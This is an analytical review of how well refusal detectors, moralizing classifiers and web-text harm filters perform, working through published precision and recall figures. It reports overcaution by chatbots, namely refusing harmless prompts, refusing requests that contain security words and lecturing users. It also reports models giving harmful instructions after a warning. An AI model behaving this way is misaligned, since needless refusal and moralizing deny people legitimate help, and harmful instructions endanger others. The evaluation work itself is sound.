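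To check the detector, three of the researchers labelled 200 responses and took the majority label for each. They agreed well with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa (which measures agreement among more than two coders) of 0.80. The detector matched the majority label on 80.0% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.60. It flagged 50% of the responses as refusals, compared with 35% for the researchers.

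1. The detector flagged 100 responses, and the people marked 70.
2. They disagreed on 20% of the 200 responses, so false positives and false negatives add up to 40.
3. The detector flagged 30 more responses than the people marked, so there were 30 more false positives than false negatives.
4. Two numbers that add up to 40 and differ by 30 are 35 and 5, so the detector made 35 false positives and 5 false negatives.
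5. Of its 100 flags, 65 were correct, a precision of 65%. It found 65 of the 70 refusals, a recall of about 93%.

The published kappa confirms the result. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The recall of 93% may not hold for the whole dataset. Campbell and colleagues describe the 200 responses as a random sample, but the detector flagged 100 of them, compared with only 291 of all 2,390 responses (12.2%). A random sample of 200 would have contained about 24 flagged responses. The researchers may have balanced the sample by the detector's label or drawn it from a different set of responses.

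If Campbell and colleagues balanced the sample, the 5 refusals among its 100 unflagged responses represent about 105 among the 2,099 unflagged responses in the full dataset. The detector would have caught about 189 refusals (65% of the 291 responses it flagged) out of a total of about 294, a recall of 64%. Because the estimate rests on 5 missed refusals, recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 85%. The published refusal rate, which Campbell and colleagues consider an upper bound, would be about right even though a third of the flags were wrong, because the detector missed about as many refusals as it wrongly flagged.

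Some of the patterns, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", were meant to catch warnings about misuse but are also likely to appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. The researchers also counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, so some of the 35 false positives may reflect a difference in how refusals are defined.

These false positives could inflate the main finding, that models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests. Helpful answers to those requests probably mention malicious files more often, which would make the detector wrongly flag them as refusals more often. Checking precision separately for the two groups would show how much of the difference is real.

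### Classifiers and language-model judges

XSTest contains 200 unsafe test prompts and 250 that only look unsafe, such as "How can I annihilate the bed bugs in my house?" Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected responses to all 450, and three of the researchers labelled each one. They then tested a phrase list and WildGuard, a moderation model that can label refusals. On the 401 responses where all three people agreed, the phrase list matched their label 90.0% of the time (a kappa of 0.80) and WildGuard 96.3% (a kappa of 0.93).

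The paper doesn't give precision or recall, but its agreement figures set a lower limit on both for the phrase list. A kappa of 0.80 at 90.0% agreement implies that chance agreement was about 50%. That can happen only if either the list or the people called about half of the responses refusals. With a tenth of the labels wrong, precision and recall must each be roughly 80% or higher, even if all the errors were of one kind. That recall is far better than the 36% or 56% in the earlier studies.

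Part of the reason may be that these figures leave out the hardest responses. The three people disagreed on 49 of the 450 responses, or 11%. When Joad and colleagues included those and used the majority label, WildGuard's agreement fell from 96.3% to 89.5%, so it matched the majority on only about a third of the disputed responses.

WildGuard's advantage over the phrase list also depends on which annotator's labels are used. On the full set, WildGuard matched the first annotator's labels 88.0% of the time, and the phrase list matched them 87.6% of the time. With the second annotator's labels, the figures were 94.9% for WildGuard and 84.1% for the phrase list.

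WildGuard agreed with individual annotators on 88.0% to 94.9% of all responses, and the annotators agreed with one another on 89.7% to 95.3%, so WildGuard did about as well as another person would have. Joad and colleagues conclude that WildGuard is at least as consistent with the annotators as they are with one another, but they compare its result on the undisputed responses with the annotators' agreement on all responses. That comparison favors WildGuard, because the annotators agree on every undisputed response by definition.

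*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) identified refusals by a vote of three classifiers, including WildGuard. Three people then labelled 50 responses, half of which the vote had marked as refusals. The vote matched the majority human label on 45, and all five errors were answers marked as refusals, so its precision was 80% (20 of 25). It missed no refusals in the sample, but the sample included only 25 unflagged responses, so up to about 14% of all unflagged responses could still be refusals.

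The three people split two to one on each of the panel's five errors, so a different three might have decided those cases the other way. WildGuard alone matched the human majority on 48 of the 50, three more than the panel that included it. The difference is too small to show that voting makes the labels worse, but there is no sign here that voting helps.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports a tougher test. Two language models judged each response, and the researchers then picked 100 responses, mostly from groups where the judges were likely to be wrong, such as long refusals and responses without the usual phrases. One researcher labelled these without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges agreed with each other on 89 responses and matched the researcher on 81 of those. In seven of the eight errors, the judges had again called an answer a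 refusal. For those 89 responses, precision was 89% (59 of 66) and recall was 98% (59 of 60). Both figures would probably be lower if they included the other 11 responses, on which the judges disagreed.

Adding a middle category may reduce this kind of error, because a judge with only two labels has to count a sympathetic but useless reply as either help or refusal. Pattison and colleagues asked a language model to sort responses into help, deflection and flat refusal. Its labels agreed with those of their two reviewers at kappas of 0.89 and 0.93, about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. The requests in that study also had little ambiguity, which may explain some of the agreement.

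None of these comparisons includes Minos, a small classifier that Nous Research built solely to detect refusals.

### A sample that measures only precision

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models questions from public opinion surveys in the Middle East and North Africa. The models were supposed to answer with a number on a scale. The study identified refusals with regular expressions and then with a small language model, Gemma-3-4B.

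Three people read 500 of the responses that Gemma had labeled as refusals and marked those that contained a substantive answer. They found 136 (27.2%), so Gemma's precision was about 73%. Their agreement was nearly perfect (Fleiss' kappa of 0.976), probably because it is easier to tell whether a response gives an answer than whether it counts as a refusal.

This sample can't measure recall, because nobody read the responses that Gemma didn't flag as refusals. Zahraei and colleagues do mention that the judge sometimes missed a refusal when a noncommittal guess followed it.

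Even the precision estimate may be too high. The researchers also wrote a rule-based screen to find answers mislabelled as refusals. It picked out 27.6% of the 500 sampled responses, but 36.5% of all 218,901 responses that Gemma had called refusals. Chance would not explain a gap that large if the 500 were a simple random sample. Human reviewers had confirmed 89% of the screen's picks in the sample. If the same share is right in the full set, at least 32% of Gemma's refusal labels are wrong, and precision is at most about 67%.

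The errors were also concentrated in a few models. Before the correction, a small Arabic model called FANAR-1.9B seemed to refuse sensitive questions 20.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Afterwards the difference was 1.9 points. Results for most of the other models changed little. FANAR tends to write long, hedged replies that drift off topic, and the judge had misclassified many of them as refusals.

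### Which responses cause the errors

The most common dispute is about responses that decline part of the request and help with the rest. When asked about bed bugs, one model in the XSTest sample wrote that it couldn't give specific pest control advice because it was an AI, then offered general information. WildGuard classified this as a refusal, and the human annotators disagreed with one another. A phrase list that included "I can't" would flag it too. The three people in the study by Howard and colleagues had written guidelines that counted any attempt at the central request as an answer, even one with warnings.

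A filter that reacts to warnings would count a response as a refusal even if harmful instructions followed the warning. Government AI institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). In languages including Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions anyway. An auditor who used such a filter to keep refusals for safety training would keep those instructions too.

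Hedged answers look like refusals, but they do everything the user asked. Zahraei and colleagues found three patterns among the responses that Gemma had mislabelled. In the first, the model says it has no data and then gives a number, as in "if I had to estimate, I would say 3". In the second, a model asked to play a resident of some country answers the question, but as an AI assistant. In the third, the model says it can't offer personal opinions and then gives the requested number as an illustration.

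A response that refuses nothing can also contain an apology or a stock phrase. *SLDR* (2026), which describes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, counts a response as a refusal if any of six entries appears anywhere in it, including "sorry", "can't", "it is not" and "it's important to". This would flag "Sorry for the mix-up, here is the corrected code" and a recipe that suggests parsley to anyone who can't find basil. Such phrases may be a fair sign of refusal when every request is harmful, as in many safety tests. But in a general fine-tuning dataset, a long answer on almost any subject could contain one of them.

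Quoted refusals cause the same problem. If a user asks for an email turning down a wedding invitation, the right response contains "I'm sorry, but I cannot attend". Stories and translations can also contain someone else's refusal. A filter needs the user's request to reliably distinguish these from the model's own refusals, but most phrase-list filters check only the response.

Some disagreements come entirely from how a refusal is defined. In the study by Howard and colleagues, two of the panel's five errors were labeling as refusals the responses to requests for Sherlock Holmes's medical records and the GPS coordinates of Wonderland. Under their guidelines, pointing out that a request is impossible is not a refusal. Von Recum and colleagues' codebook includes false premises among the reasons a model "cannot" comply, so under that codebook both labels would probably be correct, and the panel's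 precision on the same 50 responses would rise from 80% to 88%. The annotators disagreed for a similar reason about the response to one XSTest prompt, "Why are black olives so much weaker than men?", in which the model criticized the question instead of explaining the supposed weakness.

The refusals that keyword filters miss are mostly those without a stock phrase. An invented example is "I'd rather not go there, but ask me anything about how antivenoms work". A classifier can learn to recognize that such a response doesn't answer the request.

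Refusals are harder to find in languages other than English, and translating an English phrase list may not be enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science found that models tended to avoid direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, which it attributes to politeness in those cultures. A literal translation of "I cannot help with that" would miss many of these refusals. In every language except English and French, the models also sometimes mixed languages within a response, so choosing a phrase list by the language of the request could fail too. The network used a language model as a judge alongside human annotators, and concluded that people still need to check subtle cases. Most languages had only a few annotators, so the study is weak evidence of how large the differences between languages are.

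### From fresh responses to training data

All of these studies tested filters on recently generated model responses, mostly to harmful, borderline or otherwise sensitive requests. Training datasets differ in ways that could make the same filters look better or worse.

Phrase lists probably have a higher recall on older datasets such as WizardLM than the 36% or 56% measured on recent models, because the refusals in those datasets come from a single model and many open with the same few apologies. However, none of these studies tested a dataset from 2023.

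Filter performance is harder to predict on newer datasets because they often combine responses from several models with human-written text. For example, phrase matching misses many refusals by Anthropic's Opus 5. If a dataset mixes Opus 5's responses with those of an older model, a phrase list could have respectable recall overall but poor recall on Opus 5's refusals.

Earlier filtering can make a phrase list useless for counting the refusals in a dataset. If someone has already removed every response that matches the list, the refusals that remain are the ones it misses. Searching with the same list again would find none, and the dataset would seem free of refusals.

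The change in prevalence is likely to reduce precision the most. In the sample Quan and colleagues labelled, 47% of responses were refusals. The table below applies their error rates to 10,000 responses, of which 400 (4%) are refusals.

| Method | Refusals flagged | Other responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench phrase list | 226 | 362 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 357 | 181 | 66% |
| SORRY-Bench classifier | 370 | 1,177 | 24% |

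The SORRY-Bench classifier still finds the most refusals, but three of every four responses it flags now are not refusals. Quan and colleagues reasonably chose it for their study because refusals were common there and it was much cheaper to run than GPT-4o. Someone cleaning a large dataset with it would discard more than a thousand good responses to remove 370 refusals.

These figures are rough. GPT-4o's false positive rate comes from two mistakes in 106 answers, and its precision could be from about 36% to 94%. The answers were also responses to requests for toxins, which models may hedge more than answers to ordinary requests. If so, the classifier would make fewer mistakes on ordinary data than in the table. A phrase list might make more, since ordinary datasets contain more letters, stories and long explanations in which a listed phrase can turn up by accident.

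The mix of refusals in training data also differs from the mix in these tests. In most of the tests' refusals, the model declined on the grounds that it should not help, but fine-tuning data include many responses in which the model could not help, for example because the user forgot to attach a text. WildGuard labeled a response a refusal when the model asked what kind of food a friend liked before suggesting a restaurant. On a dataset full of such clarifying questions, WildGuard's precision would depend mostly on whether the codebook counts them as refusals.

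## How well filters find moralizing

Moralizing is harder to detect than refusal because writers use the same words to moralize and to describe things neutrally. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) compares two German passages about child poverty. In the first, the writer complains that a mayor ignores the problem while spending money on prestige projects, and says it is time for politicians to answer for their mistakes. The second describes a research project on how politicians discuss child poverty. Only the first moralizes, but a word list that flags it for mentioning poverty will also flag the second.

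Becker and colleagues count a passage as moralizing if it uses a moral value to support a demand. A word list can match words for the value, but it can't show whether the value supports a demand. Often the demand is unstated. One of their examples is a statement that women still earn less than men although the German constitution guarantees equality. The reader has to infer the demand that someone fix this.

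### What 3,000 moral words retrieved

The researchers started with 130 German words, such as "freedom", "fairness" and "guilt", and expanded the list to about 3,000 by adding words that appear in similar contexts. They used the list to collect five-sentence passages from seven kinds of text, including parliamentary debates, newspaper interviews and court reports. Two coders trained in linguistics independently judged whether each passage contained moralizing, and an expert settled their disagreements. The finished corpus has 11,503 passages.

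Every passage in the corpus contains a word from the dictionary, so the share of passages that moralize is the dictionary's precision. That share is 18% in the training and development sets, which make up 85% of the corpus. A filter that removed every match there would have been wrong about four times in five. The researchers built the dictionary to find passages for people to read, not to work alone.

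Precision also depends heavily on the kind of text. Across the whole corpus, 36.1% of passages from parliamentary debates moralize, compared with 5.5% from non-fiction books. A chatbot's explanation of how pensions work is probably more like the books than the debates.

In the test set, 45% of passages count as moralizing, mainly because people coded it more thoroughly. Three experts reread the test passages that the first round had labelled neutral and found 278 more moralizations. The published shares imply that the test set has about 1,730 passages, about 780 of them moralizing, so the first round had found only about 500, or 64%. It missed the rest even though the first two coders had agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71.

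The rereading explains only part of the difference. Without the 278 additions, the test set would still be about 29% moralizations, well above 18%. If experts reread the rest of the corpus and reclassified neutral passages at the same rate, the dictionary's precision there would rise to roughly 37%.

The dictionary's recall is unknown because nobody coded passages without any of its words. It may be low, since people commonly express moral concerns without moral words, according to the coding guide in *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset on morality and hate speech. The guide's example is a sports fan who promises to support a team whatever the score. "You owe him better", from the barking-dog response, has no obvious moral word either.

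Other studies give more reasons to distrust moral dictionaries. *Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionary-based measures with trained coders' annotations of moral language in German party manifestos, and none of the measures it tested followed the trends in the annotations. One problem is that dictionaries ignore whose opinion a text reports. When a conservative politician says that the Greens were already calling for "fair digital markets" a year ago, a dictionary counts the phrase as the speaker's own concern for fairness. A chatbot's neutral summary of a political debate would cause the same error in almost every sentence. Some dictionaries also largely measure text length. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), one dictionary's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with word count, which disappeared after an adjustment for length.

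### Students, experts and language models

Becker and colleagues gave 150 of the test passages to five people, with the same detailed instructions they gave to language models. Two student assistants with a few months' experience on the project marked 23% to 24% of the passages as moralizing. Three experts with more than a year's experience marked 38% on average. The language models marked 59%. In the corpus, the project's own review had labeled 73 of the 150 passages (49%) as moralizing, more than the experts marked.

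The researchers think their definition of moralizing is broader than the everyday one, and that people learn to apply it as they work. With only five people, the difference could also come partly from variation between individuals.

The choice of standard changes how good a filter looks. A filter that marks 59% of the passages can't be right more often than there are moralizations to find, which limits its precision:

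| Standard | Share it counts as moralizing | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.5% | 40% |
| Experts | 38% | 64% |
| Corpus labels | 49% | 82% |

The students' narrower idea may be the better standard for predicting what ordinary users would find preachy, though a survey of users would be better still. The experts are better for testing whether a filter follows the written definition. Using the language models as the standard would make the dictionary look much more precise, partly because the models also react to moral words.

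In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) argue that when models flag more than people do, the people are often wrong. They used more than 250,000 labels from nearly 700 people to estimate the correct answer for each text, taking into account how reliable each annotator seemed. By that standard, people missed 52.7% of the moral values in the texts on average and language models missed 19.4%, while the models wrongly flagged more (16.1% against 10.1%). But the task was to find any expression of a value such as care or loyalty, even in text that made no demands, so a model that does it well can still mistake a neutral mention of duty for moralizing.

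### Where language models go wrong

Becker and colleagues tested five models with seven prompts each. They report precision and recall averaged over moralizing and neutral passages, but one can calculate the results for moralizations alone from these averages and the accuracy. The best combination was a Cohere model with instructions based on the coders' manual. For moralizations alone, its precision was about 64% and its recall about 79%.

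The same calculation implies that about 31% of the passages counted as moralizations when the researchers scored the models, rather than the published 45%. The researchers may have used labels from before the experts reread the passages. If so, some of the apparent false positives were passages that the experts later labeled as moralizations, and the models' precision was higher than 64%.

The share of passages that Claude 3.5 Haiku marked depended heavily on its instructions. With a minimal prompt, it marked about 92%, which added little to what the dictionary had already done. With detailed step-by-step instructions and a request to explain its reasoning, it marked about 55%. Adding worked examples did not consistently help.

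Two assistants then sorted the models' disagreements with the human majority on the 150 passages. Many of the false positives were neutral uses of words such as "duty", "responsibility" and "wrong", including words inside quotations. The models had particular trouble with history, because an account of plague and war may describe terrible things without telling readers how to behave. In other cases, the five-sentence extract had cut off the context, or readers could reasonably judge the passage either way.

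Of the 85 misses the assistants examined, 51 occurred because the model did not detect the demand. In 43 of those 51, the demand was implicit, often because the writer had described a bad situation without asking anyone to change it.

Requiring several moral words before flagging a passage might remove some false positives. Among the passages on which people and models clearly agreed, 90% of the moralizations had at least five moral words, but so did 25% of the neutral passages. The difference is probably smaller in less obvious cases.

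### A proposal to separate refusals from moralizing

The project *Better Uncensored* treats refusing and moralizing separately, with a classifier for each. It also provides example texts sorted into refusals, moralizing and ordinary text. Its author criticizes earlier word lists for deleting any mention of topics such as feminism and racism, as the list related to the WizardLM filter does. The author also accuses their creators of trying to make models more conservative, but offers no evidence about their motives.

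Separate classifiers would let an auditor count polite refusals apart from helpful answers that also moralize. However, the project's description doesn't report precision, recall or agreement with human coders, so we can't tell whether the classifiers do better than the keyword lists the project criticizes.

The training examples are also only 300 characters, or about 50 words. A fragment that short can separate a moral value from the demand it supports. It also leaves out the user's request, and the user may have asked for a sermon.

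### Moralizing in chatbot replies

The Moralization Corpus consists of public discourse, in which people mostly address their demands to institutions, whereas a moralizing chatbot usually addresses the user. Nobody has tested, in any language, whether the dictionary's precision or the models' errors would be similar on chatbot replies.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the closest study of chatbots, examines how 16 models refuse 200 harmful requests. Its codebook separates three forms of moralizing: calling the request wrong, recommending something else as morally better, and stating a general principle such as "everyone deserves to be treated with respect". Two of the researchers coded 77 refusals and agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.97 or higher for all three forms. Both had helped write the codebook and practised on other examples, so new coders would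 probably agree less.

Language models had more difficulty with the same codebook. GPT-5.5's labels agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.79 for calling the request wrong, 0.65 for general principles and 0.59 for morally better alternatives. The published agreement figures imply that GPT-5.5 found 20 of the 22 refusals that recommended a morally better alternative but wrongly flagged 13 others, a precision of 61%. Claude Opus 4.8 found only 6 of the 20 such refusals it was tested on and labelled the other 14 as ordinary offers of help.

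Stock apologies are a poor guide to moralizing. According to GPT-5.5's labels, GPT-4o apologized in 94% of its refusals but called the request wrong in only 4%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 1% and 82%. A list built around "I'm sorry" would therefore flag refusals from the model that moralized least. But Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found refusals that apologize and then lecture users on what is "important" and "not appropriate".

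Li and colleagues coded only refusals, so their results don't cover responses in which the model does the task and then lectures the user. Studies of refusal differ in how they classify such responses. Howard and colleagues tell coders that a lecture is not a refusal unless the model also declines, but one of Campbell and colleagues' patterns flags any response containing "violates ethical guidelines". Neither set of labels can be used to count moralizing.

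Disclaimers are easier to define than moralizing. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) searched answers to 500 medical questions for statements that the model was not a medical professional, and reviewed answers by hand. They did not count advice to see a doctor, because it doesn't describe the model's own limits. Disclaimers fell from 26.3% of answers in 2022, when the study covered only one model, to 0.97% in 2025. The study gives no error rates for its search. A word list that counted these disclaimers as moralizing could show a steep fall in moralizing even if models lectured users as often as before.

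### Telling a warning from a lecture

A codebook for chatbot replies could combine rules from these studies. The sketch below applies those rules to invented sentences from a reply to someone who wants to remove a wasps' nest under the roof.

| Sentence | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Wasps do less harm in late autumn, when most of the colony has died." | Moral vocabulary only | "Harm" describes an effect |
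| "I'm an AI, not a pest controller." | Disclaimer | It describes the model's limits |
| "Don't burn the nest, because the roof could catch fire." | Safety warning | It names a danger and how to avoid it |
| "Killing animals for your own convenience is selfish." | Moralizing | It condemns what the user wants to do |
| "A decent person would leave the nest alone." | Moralizing | It presents another choice as morally better |

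Coders would also need rules for less obvious cases:

- Read the request first. If the user asked for a moral opinion or a persuasive speech, moral arguments in the reply are part of the task.
- Naming a sensitive topic is not moralizing. Li and colleagues' coders don't count "this request involves sexually explicit content", but they do count calling the request inappropriate for that reason.
- Answer a separate yes-or-no question for each code, since one sentence can both warn and moralize. An example is "Only a selfish person would risk burning the house down."
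- Mark uncertain cases as uncertain. Li and colleagues tell coders to leave a feature out when in doubt, which keeps false positives down but may hide the kind of implicit moralizing that Becker and colleagues' first coders missed.

Warnings about harm to other people are the hardest to classify. "The spray could kill your neighbour's bees, so tell him first" gives the user a specific fact and something to do about it, but it also supports a demand by appealing to concern for someone else. It would probably count as moralizing under Becker and colleagues' definition. Under the sketch, it would count as a warning because it doesn't judge the user or the request. A filter trained using the broader definition could remove useful warnings along with the lectures.

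Nobody has tested this codebook. A fair test would use coders who did not help write it, and would include replies that do what the user asked and replies that contain no moral words.

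## How well filters find harmful content in web text

The best-studied filter for harmful web text is the C4 word list, whose full name is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Google researchers applied it to a copy of the web made in April 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that the list was written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. A word that is unsuitable as a search suggestion may be normal on a page about contraception.

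### What the C4 word list removed

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without the word list to see what the list had removed. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but those pages held 21% of the tokens. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, against 430 for the other pages. One would expect this, since a single match is enough to delete a page and longer pages have more words that could match.

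The researchers then took 100,000 of the removed pages at random and used software to sort them into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the other groups contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, religion, gaming and infant care. The 31% is not the list's precision, because the list was also meant to catch hateful text and nobody read the pages one by one. Still, the range of topics suggests that many of the removed pages were harmless.

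Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 kinds of identity terms, such as "muslims", "whites" and "lesbians". Words for sexual orientations were more strongly associated with removal than words for races and ethnic groups. In a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers classed 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages as "non-offensive or non-sexual". Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, but if about a third of the removed pages on a subject are not, the filter is removing a lot of ordinary writing about it. The sample is small, so the true share for "gay" could easily be a quarter or a half.

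The differences between dialects were larger. A statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data estimated which dialect of English each page used.

| Variety of English | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These are removal rates, not error rates, because nobody checked how many of the removed pages in each dialect were harmful. The model was trained on tweets, and it may have assigned some pages to African American English because they contained words on the list. One of those words is a spelling of a racial slur that, the researchers note, is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it.

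C4 had few pages in African American English even before the list was applied. The list removed roughly 185,000 of them, and the remaining 255,000 or so make up only 0.07% of the finished dataset.

### Seven filters on the same pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared the C4 list with six other filters, in a study that also surveyed 55 technical reports. They took five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English pages. They used software to find the names of people in the text and look up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The samples averaged 128,025 mentions of these people. They divided the people into men and women of Western or "post-colonial" origin, and counted minorities such as African Americans in the post-colonial group.

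Two of the filters were word lists, one from C4 and the other a version of HateBase, which contains racist and misogynist terms. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective API, profanity-check, and one built with the fastText software for the Dolma dataset. The last two were quality filters, which keep pages that resemble either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

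| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
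| Quality (OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Each of the five harm filters has its highest rate for a group of women, although the differences for Perspective API are tiny. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm makes women more underrepresented in training data.

However, these filters remove so little that the overall mix barely changes. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 list, which removes the most of the five. The OpenWebText quality filter raises their share to 24.7% because it removes far more mentions of men, so it probably has more effect on who appears in a dataset. Similarly, *SLAyiNG* (2025) found that how well a language model predicted a queer slang term was related to the quality scores of sentences containing it, but not significantly to their toxicity scores.

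Harm filters that remove mentions of some groups more often than others are not necessarily making mistakes. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. Some of the removed sentences about these actors were presumably explicit, but others may have been ordinary biography.

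The most frequent matches show how the word lists flag harmless text. For the C4 list they were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", and for HateBase they were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". Since every sentence in the test named a person, many of the matches for "dick" were probably men called Dick. "Married to" appears in many ordinary biographies. Other researchers had refined this version of HateBase using a collection of hate speech, which may be how the phrase got onto the list.

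A follow-up by Stranisci and colleagues gives much larger differences between groups, but it covers only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged. Within that set, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans. Because the set leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, these percentages don't show how often a web page about Central America loses a sentence, which could be rare.

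### What overlap between filters can show

The fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but only about 950 sentences were flagged by both, or 35.8% of the fastText total. Only one classifier flagged each of the other roughly 2,900 sentences, so under any definition of harm, one of the two is wrong about each of them.

The overlap can't show which one, because no person labelled the sentences. At least three explanations fit the same counts:

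- Every flagged sentence is harmful. Both classifiers then have perfect precision, but fastText missed about 1,200 harmful sentences and profanity-check about 1,700.
- Only the 950 shared sentences are harmful. Precision is then 36% for fastText and 44% for profanity-check.
- The shared sentences are mostly harmless swearing, which sets off both classifiers, and the real harm is somewhere else.

High overlap between two filters doesn't show that the sentences they flag are harmful. Perspective API flagged only 459 sentences, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of them. These may have been the clearest cases of harm, or they may just have contained the strongest language.

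The test of the quality filters has the same weakness. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether filtering for quality also removes harmful text by counting how many of the sentences flagged by the harm filters survived it. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and either 90.5% or 93.5% of the flagged ones (the paper's table and text disagree). The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall, and the researchers conclude that quality is no substitute for safety. But the flagged sentences include every one containing "married to", and a filter that selects text like Wikipedia's would naturally keep biographies.

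### Harmful pages and pages about harm

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested filters against web pages labelled by hand as toxic (harmful), topical (only about something harmful) or safe (everything else). An article on why some people believe the earth is flat is topical, while a guide to vomiting quickly and quietly is toxic. A word list can hardly separate toxic pages from topical ones, since a page that encourages suicide and a suicide prevention page share much of their vocabulary.

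Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience of assessing harmful content, labelled 491 web pages. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. The team then wrote a detailed prompt asking GPT-4o to sort pages in the same way. The table shows how well GPT-4o found the toxic pages. "Ideological harm" covers misinformation, conspiracy theories and political radicalization.

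| Kind of harm | Toxic pages in the set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 73% | 61% |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 80% | 57% |
| Sexual | 41 | 89% | 87% |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 77% | 77% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 59% | 83% |
| Any of these | | 87% | 79% |

Sexual content was the easiest to find. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* reports a similar result for social media posts, where the service's "nudity" label had a precision of 94%. Hate was harder to find, mainly because the prompt often failed to distinguish news reports of hateful remarks, such as a politician's racist remark, from pages that promote hate. The figures for self-inflicted harm come from at most 12 toxic pages. If GPT-4o found 10 of the 12, its true recall could be from about 52% to 98%.

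On the same pages, Perspective API had a precision of 80% and a recall of 51%. Mendu and colleagues point out that its developers trained it mainly to detect hate, sexual content and bias, so it was not trained to detect drug markets or health misinformation.

The prompt worked much less well with other models. It found 55% of the toxic pages with Gemini 2 Flash, 23% with Gemma 2 27B, and 3% with a version of DeepSeek's R1. The researchers had expected a drop because they had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o. An auditor who uses a published prompt with a different model therefore can't assume the published error rates still apply. The team had also revised the prompt to improve its results on this collection of pages, so GPT-4o may do worse on new ones.

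### How the test pages limit the recall figures

Toxic pages are rare, so labelling a random sample of the web would have wasted most of the experts' time. Mendu and colleagues therefore first had GPT-4o filter a million random pages from Common Crawl, using a different, "high-recall" prompt meant to pick out any page even remotely connected with one of the harms. About 50,000 pages remained. The team chose the test pages from these, spread across topics, and added some unrelated pages for variety.

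The recall of 79% therefore applies almost entirely to pages that had already passed the first prompt. A toxic page that the first prompt missed was very unlikely to reach the experts, so it couldn't be counted as a miss for the second. Both prompts use the same model and definitions, so they probably miss many of the same pages, such as those written in coded language. If the first prompt had passed 80% of toxic pages and the second would have missed all the rest, the second prompt's recall on the whole web would be 63% (0.80 × 0.79).

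The researchers tested the first prompt on roughly 200 relevant pages, and it caught all of them. But they had found those pages by typing the topics into search engines, which tend to return pages that are obviously about the topic.

Their own figures suggest that the first prompt did miss pages. When they later ran the second prompt on a million Common Crawl pages, it marked 7.5%, or about 75,000, as toxic or topical. The first prompt was meant to keep all such pages but had kept only 50,000 out of a million. Unless the two samples were very different, either the first prompt missed at least a third of the pages that the second one marks, or the second one marks too many.

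Precision on the open web is also uncertain, because the test set is full of difficult topical pages. The published figures imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 20 of the 320 or so non-toxic pages in the test set as toxic. If it made mistakes at that rate on all non-toxic web pages, fewer than half of the pages it flagged would be toxic. If it made them only on topical pages, which seem to make up about 3.4% of Common Crawl, about nine in ten flagged pages would be toxic. Labeling by hand a few hundred of the pages it flagged in a random sample would show which estimate is closer.

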